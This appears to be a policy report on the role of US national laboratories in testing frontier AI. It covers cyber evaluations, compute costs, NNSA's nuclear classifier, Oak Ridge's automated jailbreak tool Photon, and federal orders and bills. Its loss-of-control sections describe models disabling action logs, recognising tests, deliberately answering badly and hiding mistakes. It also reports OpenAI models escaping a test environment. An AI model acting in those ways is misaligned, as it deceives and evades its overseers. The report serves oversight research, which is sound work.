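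In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, just before its developer was due to publish the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. No one was defending the simulated network, so a well-run real network would be harder for the model to attack.

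Even this test was not completely independent of companies. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was available at the time. To measure the gap, they also needed results from American models with their safeguards off, which the developers had to allow. CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPUs in a commercial cloud. It could have used a national laboratory's computer instead, which would have kept the two sets of unpublished questions on a government machine.

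Tests of an open-weight model give officials direct evidence about a danger that already exists, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They reveal less about a closed model due for release next month. If DeepSeek V4 Pro can do something dangerous, officials can assume that the best closed models can too, but if it can't, a model eight months ahead still might.

### What an evaluation costs in computing

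The computing needed for an evaluation is easy to estimate:

total FLOP = tasks × attempts at each task × tokens per attempt × FLOP per token

One of CAISI's hacking benchmarks has 285 tasks, and CAISI allowed up to a million tokens for each. Suppose a laboratory makes 10 attempts at every task and always uses the full allowance. The model then processes 2.85 billion tokens. (CAISI gives some tokens more weight than others, which this example ignores.)

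For each token, running a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If a large open-weight model has a trillion weights, it would need about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for 2.85 billion tokens. This estimate is probably too high, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

A frontier training run in late 2026 would take an estimated 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (see the earlier section), about 700,000 times as much as the evaluation. The Genesis Mission's half of Lux, equivalent to about 200 nodes, could do the evaluation in about eight hours even at 5 per cent of its rated speed. That would cost about $38,000 at $3 per chip-hour, or about $10,000 at DeepSeek's own price of $3.48 per million output tokens.

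Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further to remove its safeguards or make it better at a particular kind of task, requires additional computing. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about as much computing as the evaluation. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model must also generate the attempts it is trained on.

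| Work on a model with a trillion weights | Tokens | FLOP | Fraction of a frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 hacking tasks, 10 attempts each | 2.85 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 1/700,000 |
| One simulated network attack, 10 attempts of 100 million tokens | 1 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 1/2,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning on existing text | 1 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 1/700,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 billion | 8 × 10²² | 1/50,000 |

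Memory limits fine-tuning more than speed does. A trillion-weight model fits on one Lux node when it is only answering questions. A common method of fine-tuning all its weights stores about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes in total. That would fill at least seven nodes, which is still less than 2 per cent of the machine.

Evaluations need more computing power as models take on longer tasks. The network attack used a third as many tokens as all 285 hacking tasks together. But even 100 tasks of that length, with 10 attempts at each, would take only 1/20,000 of the computing used in a frontier training run. DOE's existing computers could easily support a large testing programme, and the main cost would be paying people to write the tasks, build the tools and check the answers.

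### Why nuclear testing suits the laboratories

Nuclear weapons are the risk the laboratories can judge best, because the laboratories hold the secret information needed to grade a model's answers about weapon design. A company's engineers don't have that information, so they might not notice when a harmless-looking answer gives away something important.

NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, the Department of Energy's overview of its national security work. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, first Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming the models, trying to get dangerous answers out of them as an adversary would.

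The results of those tests remain secret, but the tests led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA, the national laboratories and Anthropic described it publicly in 2025. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs, leaving out anything too secret to share with the company, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic does not name the laboratories that helped, but Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are the obvious candidates.

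Because NNSA couldn't share its classified information and Anthropic couldn't share its customers' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop. NNSA checked whether the answers were right. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

These figures come from too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms would be rare in real use. An overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. If something doesn't happen in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 4 per cent of harmless prompts in the long run. Almost all real conversations about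 nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a small error rate could produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors by having another system summarise groups of flagged conversations, which gave more context. The classifier also caught test messages from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. But the evidence about real use comes only from Anthropic, since NNSA can't see the conversations.

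NNSA needed Anthropic's agreement for all of this, but it could copy an open-weight model onto a classified computer, retrain it and ask it the most sensitive questions about weapon design without anyone's agreement. Such testing is the clearest case of independent capacity that DOE already has. No other civilian agency has the same combination of classified knowledge, secure computers and people who can judge the answers.

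It is less clear how much such tests matter for the overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that nuclear materials are scarce and heavily guarded, which greatly reduces the danger that AI adds. The Forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in this conclusion, but Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly write that controls on fissile material can restrain a would-be bomb maker, whereas much of the equipment for biology is widely available. The laboratories therefore have their biggest advantage in testing for nuclear misuse, which other safeguards already do the most to prevent.

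### Automated attacks at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge has a research centre for AI security, which looks for ways to attack AI systems and defend them. Its Photon software tries attacks that other researchers have published on a model, then varies the most successful ones. Many copies of the program run at once and share what they find. A jailbreak is a message designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and on Frontier, Photon can send 60,000 of them an hour, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

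The researchers ran Photon on 1,920 of Frontier's GPUs, about 5 per cent of the total, and kept them busy more than 95 per cent of the time. Oak Ridge estimates that human testers might need years to get the same results. This is one of the few kinds of AI testing in which a supercomputer is a real advantage.

The advantage is greatest with open-weight models, because the laboratory can run as many copies as its hardware can hold. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company could limit the number of messages it accepts from one customer, or block the account after the first few thousand attacks. Photon measures only how easily a model's safeguards fail, so someone with the right expertise still has to decide whether the answers would help an attacker. NNSA's staff could contribute to that judgment.

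### Why loss of control is harder to test

To test a model for loss of control, researchers usually give it an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave. They might ask it to tidy up a company's files and leave it able to switch off the program that records its actions. They then count how often the model switches the program off. The result is much harder to interpret than an answer about weapon design.

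The model may recognise that it is being tested. Its training text probably includes descriptions of similar experiments, and an invented company often has unrealistic details, such as an inbox with only six messages. A model that detects these signs may behave better than it would in real use, and testers could not easily tell whether its good behaviour would continue outside the test. The problem is milder in a chemistry test, where a model might deliberately answer badly but can't give a correct answer that it doesn't have.

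Rare misbehaviour is also difficult to rule out. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Companies run their models on far more tasks than that, so even a rate of one in a million could matter.

A public supercomputer could run three million trials in 50 hours at Photon's speed, but Photon sends short messages. If each trial were a realistic task of 100,000 tokens, running all three million on a trillion-weight model would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 35 days on Genesis's half of Lux. If the model recognised the tests, though, three million good results would give no more assurance than a thousand.

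Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. They can record the numbers the model computes as it works, look for patterns that appear during tests, and check whether the same patterns appear during ordinary tasks. They can also suppress a pattern and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. These methods are still imperfect, since a pattern may represent several things at once.

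Training records would help to explain why a model misbehaved. Suppose it switches off the recording program while tidying up files. It may have learned in training that it gets higher rewards when nobody can see its mistakes, which would be alarming, or it may have learned to close programs that slow the computer down, which is an ordinary software fault. Researchers who could see which actions had earned rewards would have a much better chance of telling which explanation was right.

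The laboratories also need people who know how frontier models behave and how training changes them, and most of those people work for AI companies. Among the national laboratories' published work, Oak Ridge's research on jailbreaks is probably the closest to the study of loss of control, but it deals with outside attacks on a model rather than what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

### Experiments on small and open models

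The laboratories could produce some of the missing training records themselves by training small models and recording everything. In an experiment that no one can run on a finished commercial model, they could train 10 models with rewards for finishing a task by any means, and another 10 with a penalty for hiding mistakes. If everything else were the same, a difference in how often the two groups hid their mistakes would show that the rewards had caused it.

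The experiment would take little of a supercomputer's time. A model with 7 billion weights, the size of Argonne's early AuroraGPT models, needs about 140 billion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. Training one takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training 20 models would take about 1.2 × 10²³. Frontier could train them all side by side in about six and a half hours, at the 35 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. The reinforcement learning would add to that, but a laboratory could probably fit the whole experiment into the computing time that its director allocates.

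Such experiments could show that a certain kind of training can lead to deception or resistance to correction. They could also help researchers develop better tests, because a team that has deliberately trained a model to hide its mistakes can check whether a test detects that behavior. Testers need this check because they otherwise have no way to know how many bad models their tests would miss.

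The results would apply to frontier models only to a limited extent. A small model may be unable to recognise a test or plan several steps ahead, so its good behaviour would be almost no evidence of how a much larger one would behave. Bad behaviour in a small model is more informative, but a larger model might learn the same habit less easily or hide it better.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the experiment at several sizes. A model with 70 billion weights would take 100 times as much computing as one with 7 billion, or about a day and a third on all of Frontier. If concealment became more common from 1 billion weights to 7 billion and again to 70 billion, researchers would have good reason to worry about a model with a trillion. The trend could change at larger sizes, so the team could also fine-tune the largest open-weight models with the same rewards. Those models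 are closer to the most advanced ones, but the researchers would know less about their earlier training.

This work would give officials better questions to ask the developer of a closed model, but it would not reveal whether that model is safe. If one kind of reward consistently made models hide their mistakes, officials could ask whether the developer had used it and request records that would confirm the answer. The law would determine whether the developer had to respond.

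## Who in the US government judges frontier AI risk, and what part do the laboratories play?

No federal law requires a developer to let the government examine a model before release, but several agencies examine new models with the developers' agreement. Since June 2026 the leading one has been the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, whose director decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. DOE was under written instructions to test frontier models from 2023 until June 2026. NNSA can still test them for nuclear risk, but the public directives of 2026 don't instruct it to do so or instruct anyone else to consider its results.

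### What President Biden asked of DOE

President Biden's October 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) gave DOE 270 days to plan its tools for evaluating AI models and start building them. The tools had to cover weapons risks as well as threats to energy and other infrastructure, and they had to work on models somewhat more capable than those available then.

The same order made companies report to the Commerce Department if they were developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of their own safety tests, including whether the model could copy itself, which is relevant to loss of control. The rule gave the government the companies' test results but no right to access the models.

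A year later, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing among three agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". NSA would run classified tests of hacking ability, and DOE would lead on nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through NNSA.

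NNSA had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model, and to test some models both before and after fine-tuning. At least once a year, DOE had to send the President a summary of its tests and recommend any corrections needed. It also had to start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), NNSA would test models on behalf of the whole government.

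In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS task force so that its AI Safety Institute, DOE and other agencies could test models together. DOE's own duties still included little work on loss of control. The 2024 national security memorandum on AI assigned tests of whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" to the Commerce Department.

### Which duties survived

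President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He left the 2024 memorandum in force until 5 June 2026, when he rescinded it and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Duty | Source | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
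| DOE builds tools to evaluate AI models | 2023 order | Ended in January 2025, though DOE may keep the tools |
| Companies report large training runs and safety tests | 2023 order | Ended in January 2025 |
| NNSA tests models for nuclear risk | 2024 memorandum | Ended as a presidential instruction in June 2026, but NNSA can continue |
| DOE reports to the President each year on those tests | 2024 memorandum | Ended in June 2026 with no public replacement |
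| DOE runs a pilot for classified chemical and biological tests | 2024 memorandum | Ended in June 2026 with no public replacement |
| Commerce tests models with companies' agreement | 2024 memorandum | Continues at CAISI under later instructions |
| NSA tests models for hacking ability | 2024 memorandum | Expanded in June 2026 |

The loss of the 2024 memorandum probably affects what happens to NNSA's test results more than the testing itself. NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, six months before President Biden signed the memorandum, so it evidently didn't need the memorandum to begin. But DOE no longer has a public duty to tell the President what it found or to recommend a response. If a scientist at Los Alamos found something alarming, her superiors would have to decide for themselves where to send it.

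The new memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could fill some of this gap by giving NNSA a testing role.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before the new memorandum. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.

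The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

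Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than its public release. If the partners use the model for a month before the public gets it, officials have another month to finish their tests and raise concerns. News reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have often described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

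The order does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for a new model. The NSA director can therefore decide that a model is covered but cannot use that decision to stop its release. The government can still restrict models under other laws. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended both models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

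Section 3 does not mention DOE. The laboratories could take part only because the three lead agencies must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". For example, NSA might let NNSA test a covered model for nuclear risk during the 30 days, if the developer's terms allowed it.

Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it was good at designing weapons or often disobeyed its operators. This may seldom matter, since the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at hacking too. But even when a model is covered, the order doesn't require anyone to test it for loss of control.

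The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in focus from the safety of AI systems, including whether they follow human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also says the framework could miss risks if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money. The administration has also cut the staff of CISA, one of the three lead agencies, by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

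### What the June memorandum gives the Secretary of Energy

The memorandum that replaced President Biden's is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. It assigns the Secretary of Energy four main tasks, all shared with other agencies.

| Task | Deadline | Possible use for testing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Help to plan national security agencies' access to advanced computing | 3 September 2026 | New secure computing sites and a "test range" for AI |
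| Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI technology | 3 October 2026 | Joint exercises in which testers attack a model |
| Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | 3 October 2026 | Laboratories might receive models that other agencies hold |
| Use the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security | None | Little, unless DOE chooses to include testing |

The computing plan is the most promising of these for the laboratories. The President's science adviser and budget director lead it, in coordination with DOE and others, and it should include building high-security AI computing centres. The test range could host the classified tests that Lux can't run, but it depends on Congress for money, and the White House did not say where it would be or which agency would run it.

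NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were assigned to write the standard test methods, also by early October. DOE has no part in this work. Leaving it out seems odd, because DOE's NNSA knows more about nuclear weapons than either of them, unless the annex or an informal arrangement includes it.

The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them, and it directs agencies to prioritize research on controllability. These provisions are the closest either June document comes to addressing loss of control, but they apply to the AI that national security agencies use. They would not cover a model that a company sells only to the public.

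Agencies that must end their contracts with an uncooperative company can have an exception for up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". If the government falls out with another developer as it did with Anthropic, a laboratory could ask to keep testing that company's models while other agencies stop using them.

### The framework that companies have seen

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. CBS News reported in September that the White House still had not published it.

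Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. The risk that developers will train their models for the test justifies keeping the benchmark secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide who takes part, how long reviews last and what happens when officials find a problem.

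Officials told the companies that open-weight models were exempt, though they were considering including them, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The laboratories can still test an exempt model after its release, but they would miss the chance to test it beforehand, which is especially valuable because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public.

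On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from four federal bodies: the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It had received no documents by 1 September, so it sued all four in the federal court in Washington. It did not sue NSA or DOE. It wants the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they accepted and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

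Protect Democracy argues that neither Congress nor the courts can supervise a process they have not seen. It also says nobody outside the process can tell whether the government tests for failures like the one in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. By contrast, OpenAI and two outside groups of evaluators published detailed accounts of that failure within about six weeks. Protect Democracy is arguing as a plaintiff, but its second argument is hard to dispute while the framework remains hidden.

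Companies have cooperated even without a published framework. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

### What has happened to CAISI

The Commerce Department's AI testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee (2026), he made it industry's main point of contact for AI testing and asked it to evaluate American and foreign models for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026.

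In early June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the National Cyber Director and the science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued in his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that CAISI's public work helped researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

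The halt was partial, since the assessment of Kimi K3 and the chemistry test made with Scale AI both came out afterwards. Neither was a review of a new American model, the kind that American officials and the public most need.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, now runs both. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

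Critics fear that political appointees will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money, ABC News reported. Congress gives the center only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The June suspension of Anthropic's models shows that CAISI's work had little influence even before these changes. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but the results appear to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White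 House's AI power center* (2026) points out. None of the officials Transformer names as taking part worked for DOE.

In September President Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of outside science advisers. His administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep to the pact.

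### Two proposals for a different arrangement

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make testing mandatory and assign it to DOE. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the current voluntary system and adding outside assessors.

| | Executive Order 14409 | S. 2938 | Federation of American Scientists |
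|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | NSA and other agencies | DOE | Federally funded research centres would check the agencies |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the government demand the weights? | No | Yes | No |
| Which risks? | Hacking | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, infrastructure and economic harm | Hacking |
| Can a bad result block a release? | No | No | No |

### Compulsory testing at DOE

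Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest models of mid-2025 already exceeded that, and a frontier training run in late 2026 probably uses about 40 times as much. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

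Developers would have to give DOE whatever it needed for its tests. On request, this could include the code, training data, weights and detailed information about how they trained the model. DOE would therefore have all four kinds of access described in the previous section.

A company that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not release the model. The minimum fine would not worry a large developer. OpenAI's $200 million pledge to the Genesis Mission equals 200 days of it. The ban on release is the more serious penalty, and it would also apply to open-weight models.

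The bill would require developers only to take part in the programme and hand over what DOE asks for, and it would not let DOE block a model for doing badly in a test. DOE would report its findings to the developer and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences. DOE would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

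Unlike the two June documents, the bill explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition includes a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or interferes with attempts to shut it down. It also covers "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding what the system can do. Some of the wording is too broad to be useful. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has behaved "contrary to its instruction", so DOE would have to decide which failures to count.

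S. 2938 does not mention the laboratories or their computers, although they would be the obvious place for this work, and it does not fund the programme. DOE would also have to study harm to labour markets and civil liberties, subjects its weapons scientists know little about.

The administration would probably object that compulsory testing slows American companies. Executive Order 14409 begins with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The supporters' best reply is that developers would not have to wait for DOE's approval. A company that supplied everything promptly could probably release its model before the tests were finished. The bill would therefore burden industry less than a licensing requirement, but it would also be weaker.

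The risk of theft is the hardest objection to answer. If DOE collected the weights of every leading model, a foreign intelligence service could steal all of them by breaking into one place. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar but milder concern about Executive Order 14409, under which federal systems may hold sensitive details about models, though those details would be much less valuable to a thief than the weights.

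DOE could reduce the danger by asking for weights only when a test required them, keeping them on a computer with no outside connection, and deleting them afterwards. It could also test some models inside the company's own data centre. Companies hold the same weights on systems that serve millions of customers, so a copy at a weapons laboratory might well be safer than theirs. But every additional copy adds some risk, and DOE would have to show that what it learned justified that risk.

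It would also be awkward for DOE to fine companies that give tools and computing to its own science programme, so it is even more important to keep its testing staff apart from Genesis.

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to DOE, which would be a simpler way to involve the department. The Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with judging a dangerous product honestly. DOE has secure facilities and staff with security clearances, but it also has close partnerships with the companies whose products CAISI would judge, so the move would replace one conflict with another. Transformer does not expect the move to happen soon. A House bill would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year, and pay for a study of whether it should leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department.

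### Adding outside assessors

Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, sees a weakness in giving one official both powers. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the agencies has the clearance and expertise to notice.

The group therefore wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The group's examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners,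 so companies could see why they had or had not received early access.

The group accepts that another layer of checking would take time and money, but argues that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and trained staff. Using them would avoid most of the cost but not the delay. If the government has a model for only 30 days, an assessor that starts after NSA has finished will have very little time. The assessors would need to work alongside NSA from the first day, or spend their time checking the benchmark between releases.

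The centres would also depend on the Defense Department for money and future contracts while checking the work of NSA, one of its agencies. They could still catch technical mistakes, since most errors in a benchmark have nothing to do with politics. They would be less reliable if NSA's leaders wanted a particular answer.

Sixteen of DOE's laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but none are among the proposal's examples. They would have some advantages as assessors, because they don't work for the Defense Department and could add tests for nuclear risks that NSA can't design. But several use free or discounted products from the companies they would assess, which weakens the main argument for choosing this type of institution.

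### Access to models and access to computers

The law probably limits what the laboratories can learn about a new model more than their computers do. By the earlier estimates, the computing for a thorough set of hacking tests costs at most about $40,000, even for a model with a trillion weights. A laboratory with a legal right to the weights could use a single node of Lux to examine a model due for release next month. If DOE bought another machine the size of El Capitan but had no such right, its staff could only run more tests on the models they already had.

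Under the 2024 memorandum, NNSA's 30 days for testing began only once it had access to the model, so a developer could postpone the test indefinitely by not sending the files. President Biden's staff evidently anticipated this, because they also told DOE to create the technical and legal means of moving companies' models to its test sites quickly, but no law required companies to send their models.

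The best evidence on the other side is Britain's AI Security Institute. It has no regulatory powers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both credit it with finding weaknesses in their 2026 models. According to Transformer, they credit CAISI with none in the same documents. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. So when companies are willing to cooperate, skilled staff may matter more than legal powers.

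A legal right to test a model matters when a company refuses testing or allows it only on terms that rule out the most revealing tests, especially retraining. A company may refuse for good reasons, such as fear of theft, and officials currently have no ordinary way to overrule it.

The government can put crude pressure on developers by forcing their models offline. After the Commerce Department did this to two of Anthropic's models in June, the company worked with officials to strengthen the models' security, and both were back within three weeks. A developer that fears another such order has a strong reason to give officials what they ask for. But the department can make that threat only if senior officials are willing to take a popular product off the market, and they might be reluctant to do so just to help a laboratory finish its tests.

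Computers would matter more if Congress gave DOE the right to demand weights. The laboratories would then need secure machines to store and run several companies' models at once, separated so that no company's staff could reach a rival's files. DOE would probably have to build or set aside a classified machine for this, though it could be much smaller than El Capitan or Lux.

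## Have government laboratories changed official judgements in the past?

A right to test frontier models would help only if officials took notice of the results. Four past disputes about other technologies suggest that officials only sometimes heed the government's own experts. DOE's experts persuaded few other agencies about Iraq's weapons or the origin of COVID-19. The directors of the weapons laboratories have more influence over judgements about American nuclear weapons, where the law requires the President to receive their written opinions. In the 1970s, researchers at the laboratories helped to tighten the safety rules for reactors, but only after outside critics had forced a public hearing.

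### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas in a tube-shaped rotor at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

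DOE's nuclear specialists disagreed the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and DOE thought they were more likely meant for rockets. Within a month it had identified the rocket, an 81-millimetre model for which Iraq had bought tubes of the same size in the 1980s. International inspectors had counted more than 66,000 of those tubes in 1996.

| Tube | Outer diameter | Wall thickness | Length |
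|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq wanted in 2001 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Tubes Iraq already used for rockets | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Rotor of the Zippe centrifuge | 76 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm |
| Rotor of the Beams centrifuge | 76 mm | 3.2 mm | About 900 mm |

The CIA relied on the tubes' similarities to two old centrifuge designs, named after the engineers Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams. The inner diameter was close to Zippe's, and the length and wall thickness were close to Beams's. DOE's analysts asked which of the two Iraq was going to build. A CIA analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate. The CIA had also claimed that Zippe's design had walls up to 2.8 millimetres thick. DOE's staff contacted Zippe, who said his were never more than 1 millimetre.

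The CIA asked Oak Ridge to test the tubes, and the laboratory found that they could enrich uranium, but badly. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, gave the figures in its 2005 *Case Study*. Iraq's earlier prototype could do four to five times as much separation as a centrifuge made from one of these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the new machines to make one bomb a year. One DOE analyst told the Senate committee that if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". DOE thought it highly unlikely that any country would choose such a route.

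### Who heard DOE's doubts

Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers that discussed the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so DOE analysts had no chance to correct them. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and was the President's chief intelligence adviser, testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that until then he could only have given the President the CIA's view.

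The WMD Commission found that the CIA did tell senior policymakers about the disagreement, but also told them that every agency thought the tubes could work in a centrifuge. This was true but misleading, because DOE's objection was that Iraq probably didn't plan to use them that way. *Alluminium tubes*, a university's copy of a New York Times investigation, reports that White House staff also learned early on of the DOE experts' doubts.

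The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, made it easier to ignore DOE by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. DOE had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received the paper. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

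That month the CIA also gave its evidence to a team of contractors, who endorsed its view a day later without consulting DOE. An official told the New York Times that experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge supported the CIA. DOE officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, told the Senate committee that the vast majority of those experts did not.

However, the laboratory's experts may not have been unanimous. National Review quotes a passage from a book that gives the CIA's side. According to the passage, a team from Oak Ridge that included people who had built centrifuges thought the tubes were better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. If these were the same contractors, they had seen only the evidence the CIA chose to show them.

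### What the 2002 estimate concluded

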